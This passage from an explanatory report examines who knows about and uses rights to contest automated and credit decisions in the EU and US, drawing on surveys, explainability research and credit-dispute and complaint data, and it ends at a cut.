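Education again separates people more than trouble with bills does, but the gap between the working class and the upper middle class is almost as wide as the education gap. People probably consider income, job and schooling together when they place themselves in a class, so the class figures cannot isolate the effect of income. They are still a good reason not to conclude from the bills question that economic position hardly matters. None of these percentages is adjusted for other differences between the groups, such as age.

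Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. *Your rights matter* (2020), a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), found that 71% of people in the EU had heard of their national data protection authority. The Commission's figure in 2019 was 57%. FRA's question gave the authority's name, while the Commission asked whether people had heard that such an authority existed. People may recognise a name without knowing what the body does, or think they recognise it.

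More recent EU surveys cover digital rights in general. The Lisbon Council's *Awareness of Fundamental Rights Applied Online* reports that 59% of people knew in 2025 that fundamental rights apply online, from 39% in Bulgaria to 82% in the Netherlands. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that 51% of Europeans in early 2026 thought the EU protected their digital rights well, up from 44% in the previous survey. This confidence doesn't show that people know how to contest a decision such as a refused loan.

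People may also not know that software is involved in a decision. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. While 93% had heard of driverless cars, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Some of those who hadn't heard of AI for loans may know that lenders use credit scores but not think of scoring as AI.

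The same survey found strong support for these rights. 65% of people said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were procedures for appealing its decisions, and 61% said the same about information on how AI reached decisions about them. People on lower incomes were more likely to think that the concerns about AI outweighed the benefits, even after the researchers accounted for other characteristics. This scepticism could make them more likely to suspect a mistake, if they know that software was involved.

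### Did 8% of Europeans really use the right?

The 2019 survey covered countries with about 430 million people aged 15 or over. If 8% of them had exercised the right to have a say in an automated decision, that would be roughly 35 million people. No complete count of Article 22 requests exists, but the available evidence suggests that the survey figure is much too high.

The Commission counted about 145,000 queries and complaints to European data protection authorities in the GDPR's first year. These covered all subjects, and many concerned marketing or video surveillance. If one in a hundred of those 35 million people had complained to the authorities about the response they received, there would have been 350,000 complaints about automated decisions alone. The survey question had no time limit, so some people may have used similar rights under the earlier EU directive, but this is unlikely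 to explain such a large difference.

Companies' accounts also suggest low use. Kwon and colleagues cite service providers that received no access requests and fewer than ten requests to delete a profile in a year, which was less than they had expected. These are only a few companies, and a large bank would receive far more. The requests concerned access and deletion rather than automated decisions. But more Europeans say they have used those two rights than their rights under Article 22, so companies that receive few access and deletion requests probably receive even fewer under Article 22.

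Court cases are weaker evidence of whether people know about and use these rights, because few disputes of any kind reach court. The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in the SCHUFA ruling, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply.

There are several reasons why people might say they had used the right when they had not:

- **The question was broad.** Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, but the survey asked about a right to "have a say when decisions are automated", with a loan as the example. Someone who had phoned a bank after a refusal, or changed what a website recommended, could reasonably have answered yes.
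- **People often cannot tell who or what made a decision.** They may have complained about a decision that an employee took.
- **The question was part of a series.** Someone who had just reported using several other rights may have continued to answer yes without much thought, or wanted to appear well informed.

Even a small proportion of wrong answers can greatly inflate a survey's figure for something rare. If only 1% of people had used the right, but 7% of the others mistakenly said they had, the survey would show about 8%.

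Comparing this right with the others gives another reason for doubt. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of their data, but only people who have faced an automated decision can contest one. Yet 20% of those who had heard of this right said they had used it, not far below the 28% for the right of access.

The survey could also have missed some people who had used a right, because respondents could report using one only if they said they had heard of it. For example, it would not have counted an applicant who, without knowing that the law provided for this, persuaded a bank to have an employee review a refusal.

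The 8% is a share of all respondents, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how many people with grounds to contest a decision did so. If one person in ten had grounds, 8% would mean that four-fifths of them had acted. That is hard to believe, because injured patients and other people with strong claims rarely pursue them.

### Many people who intend to use their rights do not

In a survey described by Kwon and colleagues, about 40% of people said before the GDPR took effect that they would "definitely" use the right to have their data deleted. In follow-up surveys one and two years later, only about 15% said they had done so. Those who did not may have forgotten, given up or found no company whose records they wanted to erase. The figures show that intentions are a poor guide to what people do, but they don't show how many people needed the right and failed to use it.

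The review also found several reasons people do not want to use their data rights. Some trust the companies that hold their data, and some do not mind what happens to it. Others find the process tiring, even with tools designed to make it easier, or fear what they might learn. Some participants in studies of automated decisions found the explanations boring and irrelevant.

People are more interested in these rights when a decision matters to them. Kwon and colleagues cite studies in which people wanted more strongly to avoid automated decisions about insurance, mortgages and exam results. Some people also take more care with especially sensitive information. Users of genetic testing services, for example, download their data and follow changes to the privacy policy. The low use of deletion rights may therefore not reliably predict what people do when software refuses them a mortgage.

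Lack of knowledge is easier to fix, at least in an experiment. After a short video about the right to avoid automated decisions, 80% of American and 64% of British participants found the right "extremely clear". But people who understand a right in a study may still not use it against a bank.

None of these surveys links actual Article 22 requests to the income or education of the people who made them. The 2019 survey data could show which groups say they have used the right, but those answers have all the problems described above. Banks are better placed to find out, because they usually know a loan applicant's income and receive any request for review. The EU's new consumer credit rules require applicants to be told of their right to a review after an automated refusal, so banks' records could show whether richer and poorer applicants who receive the same notice are equally likely to request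 a review.

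## What explanations do people get, and who can understand them?

A US lender that refuses an application usually gives its reasons in a few short phrases, such as "limited credit experience". A European company that answers an access request may send anything from a paragraph to a folder of data files. Both kinds of answer usually leave out how much each factor mattered and what would have changed the result.

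### From a score to a few phrases

Take an invented credit score with three inputs:

score = 700 − 2 × utilisation − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years of credit history

Utilisation is the percentage of a credit card limit that the applicant has used. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 600. An applicant with a utilisation of 80%, two missed payments on file and three years of credit history scores 475, so the lender refuses. It then produces its reasons in four steps:

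1. It chooses a reference point to compare the applicant with. Suppose it takes the average of applicants who scored just above the pass mark: a utilisation of 45%, half a missed payment and five years of history, which comes to 615 points.
2. It divides the shortfall of 140 points among the inputs. In a simple formula like this one, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant and the reference point. Utilisation accounts for 2 × (80 − 45) = 70 points, missed payments for 60 and length of history for 10.
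3. It ranks the inputs by the points they cost and keeps the top few.
4. It replaces each input with a standard phrase. The notice might list "balances too high compared with credit limits", "delinquent past or present credit obligations" and "limited credit experience".

The ranking depends on the reference point, and US rules give lenders some choice of which to use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in its *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, says lenders may compare an applicant with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. They may also use other methods that produce substantially similar results. But Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, describe a common practice of setting the reference point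 at or near the maximum values of the inputs. They consider a middle value, such as the median, more reasonable.

In the example, each of these choices puts a different reason first. The figures in brackets are the points the applicant lost on each input.

| | Applicant | Just above the pass mark | All applicants | Best possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 80% | 45% (70) | 50% (60) | 0% (160) |
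| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 (60) | 0.2 (72) | 0 (80) |
| Years of history | 3 | 5 (10) | 9 (30) | 40 (185) |
| Score | 475 | 615 | 637 | 900 |
| Leading reason | | High balances | Missed payments | Short history |

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a similar effect in simulated credit files. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their credit card limits. The model and the applicant's file stayed the same, but the largest deduction depended on who the applicant was compared with. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the applicant lost the most points for the delinquency. Compared with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their limits on average, the applicant lost the most points for credit card use.

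The second step is harder for machine-learning models because their inputs can interact. Suppose that the lender deducts another 30 points from anyone who has both a utilisation above 70% and at least two missed payments. Neither input triggers the deduction alone, so it is unclear how to divide the 30 points between them. Nair and colleagues adapted the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The lender changes the inputs one at a time from the reference point to the applicant's values, repeats this in every possible order and averages each input's effect. Three inputs can change in six orders. Whichever of the two relevant inputs changes later triggers the deduction. Each does so in three of the six orders, so each receives 15 of the 30 points.

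The applicant sees very little of this. The notice does not have to state the pass mark, the points lost on each factor or the group that the lender used for comparison. The phrases used can also obscure the actual factor. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB gave the example of an algorithm that refuses someone because of their profession. A lender that cited "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. The agency withdrew both of its circulars on AI, along with other guidance, in May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows.

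Congress had two purposes for these notices. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, it hoped that refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". It also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this second purpose as further support for requiring lenders to disclose every principal reason. A notice could discourage discrimination even if no applicant understood it, but applicants need to understand it to learn from it.

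Some evidence suggests that many people do not understand credit decisions. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions* reports an October 2025 survey of 2,199 cardholders, in which 63% said they did not clearly understand how card companies decide to change credit limits. One-third of cardholders, and nearly 60% of those with poor credit scores, felt that at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair. This is weak evidence about notices because a card company co-produced the research, the questions concerned credit limits, and people reported their own understanding without taking a test.

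### What a counterfactual explanation adds

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have raised the applicant's score to the pass mark. The applicant in the example needed another 125 points, so the lender could have written: "We would have approved your application if you had used 17% of your credit card limit instead of 80%."

This is easier to act on than a list of reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither of the two official methods for choosing reasons compares the applicant with the decision boundary, the line between refusal and approval. An applicant who read "balances too high" and cut their utilisation to 45%, the average for people just above the pass mark, would score 545 and fail again.

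But a decision rarely has just one counterfactual. The same applicant would also have passed with no missed payments and a utilisation of 57%, or with 28 years of credit history and nothing else changed. The lender has to choose which to mention. Nair and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest change that would lead to approval, if necessary only among inputs the applicant can influence. They also warn that the boundary is estimated from past data, and that a reference point that differs for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

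A counterfactual can also draw attention away from a mistake. If the two missed payments belonged to somebody else, the reason "Delinquent past or present credit obligations" would prompt the applicant to check their credit file, but the counterfactual about credit card use would not. Correcting the file would raise the score only to 555, so the applicant would also need to know the pass mark to see that a successful dispute would not be enough for approval. Applicants need to know what the lender believed about them to contest a decision, and what to change to be approved next time.

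### What people receive when they ask

European insurers' replies to customers show how companies interpret "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dexe and colleagues started in Sweden, where seven people each asked a different home insurer how it had set their premium. Together, these insurers held 90–95% of the market. The customers sent their requests between December 2018 and March 2019, and no insurer gave a complete answer.

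*Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022) added Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland, bringing the total to 26 insurers. Real customers sent the requests, citing Article 15 and inviting an explanation in either formulas or words. Each insurer received only one request, because several identical ones might have alerted it to the study.

Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming any factor in the price. The other 21 named at least one, most often the address, but only four explained how any of them affected the price. One Danish insurer, for example, wrote that it charged less in neighbourhoods with a low risk of burglary. None of the replies told customers how much a factor would have to change to alter their premium. The Danish replies alone ranged from 45 to 661 words, and some came with long policy documents.

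Several insurers denied making any automated decisions. A Finnish company described its price as an offer rather than a decision, and a Polish one wrote that its automated system played only a supporting role. Many insurers cited business secrecy, although some of them were otherwise quite forthcoming.

The study covered conventional insurance pricing, and insurers made little use of AI at the time. A home insurance premium may not affect people seriously enough to fall under Article 22, so some companies may have disclosed more than the law required. The study had only one customer per company, so it cannot show whether insurers answer some customers better than others.

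Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, looked at more countries but did not examine any replies to requests. They sent a survey to the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, received 21 completed forms and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. Many authorities skipped the most relevant questions:

| Information | Companies usually provide it | It is essential |
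|---|---|---|
| Data that the company inferred about the person | 8 of 12 | 13 of 16 |
| The category or profile it placed the person in | 7 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| How the algorithm or other tool works | 3 of 10 | 11 of 16 |
| The program code | 0 of 10 | 1 of 16 |

Only one of eight authorities reported that companies usually told people the advantages and disadvantages that automated processing had for them. Ten of the 21 authorities reported that companies cited trade secrets or intellectual property when people complained about access. These are the authorities' impressions, and authorities mostly hear about requests that went wrong.

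The authorities reported hardly any complaints about explanations of automated decisions. Only the Maltese and Spanish authorities mentioned one each, although about half kept no separate figures on access complaints. In the Spanish case, a company had refused someone a credit card and then given an incomplete answer about the reasons. The authority ordered the company to answer fully.

*Human-GDPR Interaction* (Bowyer, Holt and colleagues, 2022) followed ten people who made 41 requests to 28 organisations, including Facebook, Tesco and the insurer Direct Line. The participants asked for their personal data in general, and also for explanations of how the organisation had used it in decisions. The researchers interviewed them three times, read privacy policies with them and gave them a detailed template for the requests.

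Thirty-two requests produced at least some data, and the participants judged every reply incomplete. Organisations usually returned what people had typed in themselves. They returned information about how they had handled the data, including its use in decisions, in only 4% of cases. Participants named 15 things they hoped to learn about what companies inferred from their data, and they fully learned one of them. A Direct Line customer received the data behind her driving score but could not tell how the company had calculated it.

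Even complete files were hard to use. Many came in technical formats, full of internal codes and without a summary. One participant could read hers more easily after a researcher showed her an online tool for formatting such files. Another had to ask a company roughly six times before she got her data. Participants said they might have given up without the coaching.

The participants recruited through contacts at Newcastle University were better placed than most people to get usable answers. All were between 20 and 40, and most already knew their rights. The volunteers in the insurance study were mainly colleagues and acquaintances of researchers. If people like these receive partial answers and struggle to read them, people with less education and no help probably fare worse, but neither study included enough such people to check.

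All three studies took place before the CJEU's 2025 ruling on what an explanation must contain. Companies may answer better now, at least when Article 22 clearly applies.

### Who understands an explanation?

A design that helps the average reader may help well-educated readers most. An experiment can test this only if it measures participants' backgrounds, including their education, as well as how much they understand.

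In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Some participants could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others saw a fixed display. The study also varied whether participants saw the algorithm's inner workings. Both interactivity and seeing the inner workings improved understanding, though interactivity helped more and took longer. These are average effects, so they don't show whether the gap between people with more and less education narrowed or widened. The extra time is also a bigger obstacle for people with little to spare, such as someone reading a refusal between work shifts.

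*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied 199 people making decisions with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some versions of the system pushed participants to think for themselves, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these versions than with ones that simply showed a suggestion and an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. To look for unequal effects, the study also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who enjoy it more benefited more from the versions that pushed them to think, which widened the gap between them and other participants.

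These participants used AI as an adviser, and nobody was making a decision about them. A refused applicant has a stronger reason to concentrate. But if a bank asked customers to work through an interactive explanation, those who like such tasks could still benefit most.

People with technical knowledge also misread explanations. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan et al., 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived different kinds of explanation. Both groups trusted numbers too much, though for different reasons. The study examined perceptions, so it cannot show whether any of the explanations narrowed a gap in understanding. But it suggests that adding a precise-looking score to a notice could make the decision seem more reliable than it is, even to experts.

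None of these results shows how well readers with weak numeracy can use an explanation such as "17% instead of 80%". Someone who does not know how to calculate a percentage of a credit limit cannot tell from that explanation how much to pay off.

Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in German Credit, a set of old bank records that researchers often use for testing. The refusal gives the applicant's estimated risk as 70%, above the 25% limit for approval. The main reason it gives is the length of the loan, 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It adds that the applicant's credit history counted in their favour.

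This letter contains far more information than a standard phrase, and it correctly reports the size, direction and order of the main factors. Those checks measure the letter's accuracy, not what readers learn from it. A plain-language letter could narrow the gap in understanding by removing jargon, or widen it if less confident readers give up on a page of percentages. To find out, researchers would need to have people with different levels of education read both the letter and a standard notice, then answer questions about them.

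Such an experiment would also need participants whom earlier research tends to miss. Online studies leave out people who rarely use the internet, and they are a poor way to reach people who read with difficulty or do not speak the language well. Participants in these studies are usually paid to read about an imaginary decision, so they do not have the worry of a real refusal. That worry could make people read more carefully or keep them from absorbing what they read.

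### The same advice can cost a poorer applicant more

Someone can understand an explanation and still be unable to use it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can influence. Applicants can influence their debts, for example, but not their age. For models that add up weighted inputs, like the invented score above, the paper's method searches for changes that would lead to approval and can show when none exists. In its credit scoring experiments, ordinary choices in building a model could significantly affect people's recourse.

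An explanation can give a true reason for a refusal without telling the person everything they must change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) sets out a test for this problem in explanations that language models write when an access-control system denies a request. The test checks whether the stated reasons are true, and separately whether the system would allow the request if the person changed exactly the facts given as reasons and nothing else. If a request breaks two rules and the explanation names only one, the explanation passes the first check and fails the second. A language model does the judging, so the test provides little evidence of how people would interpret the advice.

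Some explanations also suggest what to do. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) compares plain counterfactuals with versions that add an action. For example, the plain version states which credit rating would have changed the decision, and another adds what would produce that rating, such as six months of missed card payments. Participants in its online study generally preferred explanations that included actions, but this also depended on whether the actions were feasible.

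What people can feasibly change depends on how much money they have. Suppose two people each have a credit card limit of $2,000 and owe $1,600, and the lender tells them to reduce their utilisation from 80% to 17%, which means paying off $1,260 each. That takes three months for someone who can spare $500 a month, but about two years for someone who can spare $50, even without interest, and an emergency in that time could push the balance back up.

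A higher credit limit would have the same effect without any repayment. With a limit of about $9,400, a debt of $1,600 would be 17% of the limit. But in the PYMNTS survey, card companies turned down 67% of the people who asked for an increase, and people with lower credit scores were especially likely to be refused.

The German Credit applicant has a similar problem. Asking for a shorter loan only means changing a number on the form, but repaying the same sum in 18 months instead of 48 makes each instalment about 2.7 times as large, before interest. An applicant with a good salary can manage that, but not one who chose 48 months because they couldn't afford larger instalments.

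In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta and colleagues (2019) measured how far refused people in each group were from the decision boundary and trained models to make the average distances more similar. In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) objected that this distance doesn't account for how one change leads to others. For example, a better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets their length of employment to zero, which may lower their score.

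The two cardholders show another limit of measuring distance. They have the same utilisation and the same number of points to gain, so a model that equalised distance would treat them as equally well off. To compare how hard it would be for each of them to gain those points, a lender would need to know how much each can spare each month. It could estimate this from income and regular expenses, which many lenders already collect, but it usually wouldn't know whether an applicant has savings elsewhere or a relative who can lend them $1,260.

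## Who disputes credit records in the United States?

Americans with low credit scores dispute their credit records more often than people with high scores, and disputes are more common in majority Black neighbourhoods than in majority white ones. This does not fit the idea that better-off people make more use of their rights, though people with low scores may have more errors to dispute.

Credit record disputes concern the contents of a person's credit file. Lenders and debt collectors report people's accounts to three national credit bureaus, and software calculates credit scores from the files. The main studies cover these files and conventional credit scores rather than individual lending decisions, automated or not.

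### Where disputes are most common

*Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler, 2021) uses the CFPB's sample of about five million anonymised records from one of the three bureaus. Lenders must add a dispute flag to any account they report while the customer is disputing it. Sandler counted these flags on accounts opened between 2012 and 2019. The table shows the percentage of accounts flagged at least once.

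| Type of account | Majority Black areas | Majority Hispanic areas | Majority Asian areas | Majority white areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Student loans | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Credit cards | 4.7% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Store cards | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

For car loans, student loans and store cards, people with a dispute were roughly twice as likely as other borrowers to have a credit score below 620. Sandler used scores from the quarter before the person opened the account, so in most cases the disputed information could not have lowered them.

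A well-paid person who misses payments can have a low credit score, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a low income. Sandler published no dispute rates by income, but did check whether income explained the difference between neighbourhoods. Among people of similar age and credit score in areas with similar median incomes, the gap between majority Black areas and others was somewhat smaller but did not disappear.

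Dispute flags miss many disputes. Sandler saw each record only once a quarter, so a dispute that began in April and ended in May did not appear in the data. People may also have disputed an error with one of the other two bureaus. The main analysis excluded debts that lenders had passed to collectors, although almost 5% of these had a dispute, a higher share than for any type of account in the table.

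### Who has errors to dispute?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, looked for errors in credit reports for its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). In the study, 1,001 people went through their reports from all three credit bureaus by phone with a researcher. When someone found a possible mistake that could affect their score, the team wrote the dispute letters and sent them to the participant with stamps, so the participant only had to add a few details, sign the letters and post them.

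| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could affect their score | 263 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category for car loans | 52 | 5% |

Only one of the 263 decided not to dispute, although the team could not confirm that 23 of the others had mailed their letters. Far fewer people file disputes without this kind of help. An industry press release, PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, cites a 2012 CFPB estimate that 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file disputes. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a reliable use rate, partly because errors can build up over years.

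An industry-funded study by the research group PERC also suggests that people dispute more when they have help. Participants checked their reports alone, using written instructions, and disputed information in 5.4% of them, compared with 19.3% in the FTC's study. However, PERC's sample had more people with high credit scores, who tend to have fewer errors, so help probably explains only part of the difference.

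About 19% of the FTC's participants with no education beyond high school had an error whose correction changed their credit score, compared with 11% to 12% of those with more education. The figure was 22% for Black participants and 11% for white participants. Once the FTC's economists accounted for credit scores, age and race, education no longer made a significant difference, but white participants were still less likely than others to have such an error. The economists suggested this was because non-white participants had more debts in collection and more negative public records, and so more entries that could be wrong.

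These are small numbers, with only 24 people in the least educated group and 29 Black participants having a score change. Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, and they were much better educated than the general population. But all participants received the same help, so the figures are a better guide to whose records contain errors than the number of disputes.

### Why do people with low scores dispute more?

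When the CFPB announced Sandler's results, its director, Rohit Chopra, blamed error-ridden credit reports. Sandler had no measure of errors, so he could not show this, but the FTC's figures make it plausible. Black participants in the FTC's study were about twice as likely as white participants to have an error that affected their score. In Sandler's data, accounts in majority Black areas were between 1.9 and 3.5 times as likely as those in majority white areas to have a dispute flag, depending on the type of account. Errors could therefore explain much of the difference, though the comparison is rough because the FTC counted people and Sandler counted accounts in neighbourhoods.

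Loan refusals are another possible cause. Lenders turn down people with low scores more often, and a refusal based on a credit report brings an adverse action notice offering a free copy, which gives the recipient a reason to check their file and an easy way to do it. If this explains many of the disputes, the notices are working as Congress intended for people who struggle to get credit. But Sandler's records don't show who received a notice. Controlling for credit scores doesn't fully account for refusals either, because people with the same score may apply for loans at different rates.

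Some disputes come from credit repair companies, which charge people to try to remove negative entries from their files. Their likely customers are people with low scores. AFSA's *CFPB Reports on Credit Disputes* (2021), a response from a lenders' trade group, points out that Sandler did not examine how many disputes these companies submitted. If the companies dispute many accurate entries, the number of disputes overstates both how many errors there are and how readily people challenge them.

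The credit bureaus' trade group, CDIA, argues that credit repair is very common. According to its *Credit reporting our obligation to consumers* (2022), 45% of the complaints about credit reports sent to the CFPB appear to use a template, which CDIA treats as a sign of credit repair. This is weak evidence, because people who write their own disputes also use templates, and the FTC has published a sample dispute letter for them to copy.

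Identity theft produces real errors, so it may be one reason some groups have more of them. In the FTC's study, most reports with a disputed collection account included a debt the participant said was not theirs, and the bureaus changed 61% of those reports. But a stranger's debt can also appear because a bureau has mixed up two people's files. A dispute flag does not show what the person objected to, so Sandler could not tell identity theft from a wrong balance or a payment wrongly recorded as late.

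How quickly lenders remove dispute flags may also affect the figures. Flags often stay on a record well after the 30 days normally allowed for an investigation. If lenders that serve people with low scores are slower to remove them, Sandler's quarterly snapshots would include more of those people's disputes. Sandler left open whether this contributes to the differences between groups.

The dispute data therefore show that age, credit score and neighbourhood income do not fully explain the gap for majority Black areas. Errors, refusals, credit repair, identity theft and lenders' reporting habits could all contribute, and the data do not distinguish between them. To do that, a researcher would need to know who received a refusal notice, who wrote each dispute and what it was about. Lenders have records of the notices, and the bureaus have the dispute letters.

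### What people obtain from a dispute

Of the 262 people in the FTC's study who had disputes to file, 97 had all of them resolved, 109 had some resolved, and 56 got no change. A resolved dispute doesn't always mean the person was right, because a bureau must also delete information that the lender fails to verify.

When participants disputed the same item with all three credit bureaus, the bureaus treated it differently in 30.5% of cases. A person who checks and disputes only one report may therefore still be refused a loan by a lender that uses another.

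The FTC later surveyed 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Thirty-seven now accepted that the information was correct, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up their disputes, even though they had received more help than most people get.

Sandler's data show what happened to disputed accounts of each type, without revealing whether the person got what they wanted.

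| | Car loans | Student loans | Credit cards | Store cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before the dispute | 596 | 571 | 672 | 616 |
| Average change in score just afterwards | +6.3 | +13.4 | +3.2 | +6.2 |
| Behind on payments before the dispute | 39% | 33% | 21% | 38% |
| Typical later outcome | Over 40% closed within four years | About 40% deleted within four years | Many stayed open with the flag removed | More often closed or deleted than credit cards |

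Many of the car loans closed because the borrower had paid them off. Student loans often disappear from credit files when a borrower combines several into one. Deletions were only about 30% more common for disputed student loans than for others. The 13% of disputed student loans that disappeared in the next quarter are more likely to be successful disputes. Credit card holders may have been disputing a single purchase, and winning that dispute would leave the account open.

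Changes in score also varied widely around the average. One person in ten gained more than 40 points, and one in ten lost 30 or more, although scores often change this much for other reasons. Sandler did not break the outcomes down by score or neighbourhood, so we cannot tell from the study whether better-off people win more of their disputes.

### Complaints to public agencies

People who cannot resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and tries to get a response, generally within 15 days. The CFPB's *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (2021) compares neighbourhoods by the number of residents who complained about credit between 2018 and 2020.

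People in both the poorest and the richest areas complained more than those in the middle. In neighbourhoods where the median income was about 40% of that of the surrounding area, around 1.3 people per 1,000 complained. The rate was 1.0 where incomes were average and 1.2 where they were twice the average. Among people who complained, 55% in lower-income areas did so about credit reporting, compared with 42% in higher-income areas. People in richer areas complained more often about applying for loans and about how lenders managed loans that were up to date.

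Complaint rates also rose with the share of Black residents. Areas where more than 95% of residents were Black had about twice the complaint rate of areas where about 5% were. The CFPB suggested that knowledge of the complaint process might have spread within some Black communities.

Complaints to other agencies follow a somewhat different pattern. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, analysed 7.1 million complaints made from 2014 to 2018 to organisations including the FTC, the CFPB and the Better Business Bureaus, which are private bodies that handle consumer complaints. Complaint rates were higher in areas with more college graduates. They were also higher in middle-income areas than in poor ones, but no higher in upper-middle-income areas than in middle-income ones. Heavily Black areas also had higher rates, especially of complaints to the CFPB.

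All these figures count complaints per resident, so they reflect both how often people are harmed and how readily they complain. An earlier paper, *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018), separated the two using nine legal cases in which companies' own records identified the victims. The frauds included charging people who had applied for payday loans, selling fake computer security and promising business opportunities that did not exist. Raval could describe only eight of the cases, and none of those concerned credit reports.

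Raval compared the ratio of complaints to victims across zip codes, adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. The ratio was 61% lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents, and 43% lower in an entirely Hispanic area than in one with no Hispanic residents. It was 31% higher where the median income was twice as high, but the share of college graduates had no clear effect. As in the CFPB's study, these are differences between areas, and the people who complained may not be typical of their neighbours.

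Raval tested whether victims in minority areas complain less because they do not realise they have been cheated or do not know where to go. The gaps were still large in cases where victims typically lost thousands of dollars, and so would be likely to notice and look for help. Raval thought lower trust in other people was a more likely reason, but described the evidence for it as limited. Distrust of government did not seem to be the cause, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus showed the same pattern.

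### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Sandler's data suggest that majority Black areas have more disputes per account, while Raval's suggest that these areas have fewer complaints per fraud victim. Both can be true if majority Black areas have many more errors.

But Raval's result may not apply equally to credit records. Car loans in majority Black areas were 3.5 times as likely to have a dispute flag as those in majority white areas. If people there were also 61% less likely to dispute an error, errors would have to be about nine times as common to explain that gap. The FTC found that errors that changed a score were only about twice as common among Black participants as among white participants. The samples are too different for this calculation to show that Black borrowers dispute a larger share of their errors, but it doesn't support the idea that they dispute a much smaller share.

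Credit disputes might differ from complaints to public agencies. Refused applicants learn about their right to dispute from the lender's notice, just when they need it, whereas fraud victims have to find the right agency on their own. Correcting a credit file can also help the person who disputes it get a car loan, while the benefits of a complaint to an agency often go to other consumers, as Raval points out. People who expect little from public institutions may therefore still dispute an error that keeps them from getting a loan.

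Better-off areas may also get more from complaining. Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, found that CFPB complaints from low-income and Black zip codes were 30% less likely to end with the company paying the person. Richer and poorer areas had submitted equal shares of the complaints. The gap was very small under the Obama administration and grew under the first Trump administration, which suggests that companies may respond to how strict they expect the agency to be. But the CFPB redesigned its complaint form in April 2017, soon after the change of administration, and has warned that this could have affected comparisons between the two periods.

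### More complaints and a weaker agency

Credit reporting complaints to the CFPB rose from about 99,500 in 2018 to 271,000 in 2020, while the number of people making them rose from about 38,600 to 86,200. Part of the increase therefore came from people who complained about several companies, which the 2017 complaint form made easier. In 2024 the CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints, most of them about credit reporting. AI tools that draft complaints could increase the number further even if errors in credit records don't increase.

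The bureaus have long argued that many of these complaints have no merit. CDIA says just under 13% of complaints led to a change in the person's report, and concludes that most concern typing mistakes and other superficial errors. But a complaint can also fail because the bureau did not investigate it properly. The CFPB (2023) found that the bureaus' policies for dealing with supposedly unfounded complaints had harmed consumers. In the FTC's study, where the team helped people identify errors and write letters, 79% of those who had disputes to file obtained at least one change.

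In July 2025, Congress cut the maximum funding the CFPB can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half, leaving it less money to check how companies respond to complaints. If Haendler and Heimer are right that poorer areas lose most when companies expect weaker enforcement, the cut could widen the gap in outcomes even if people in those areas complain just as often.

### A dispute does not challenge the lender's model

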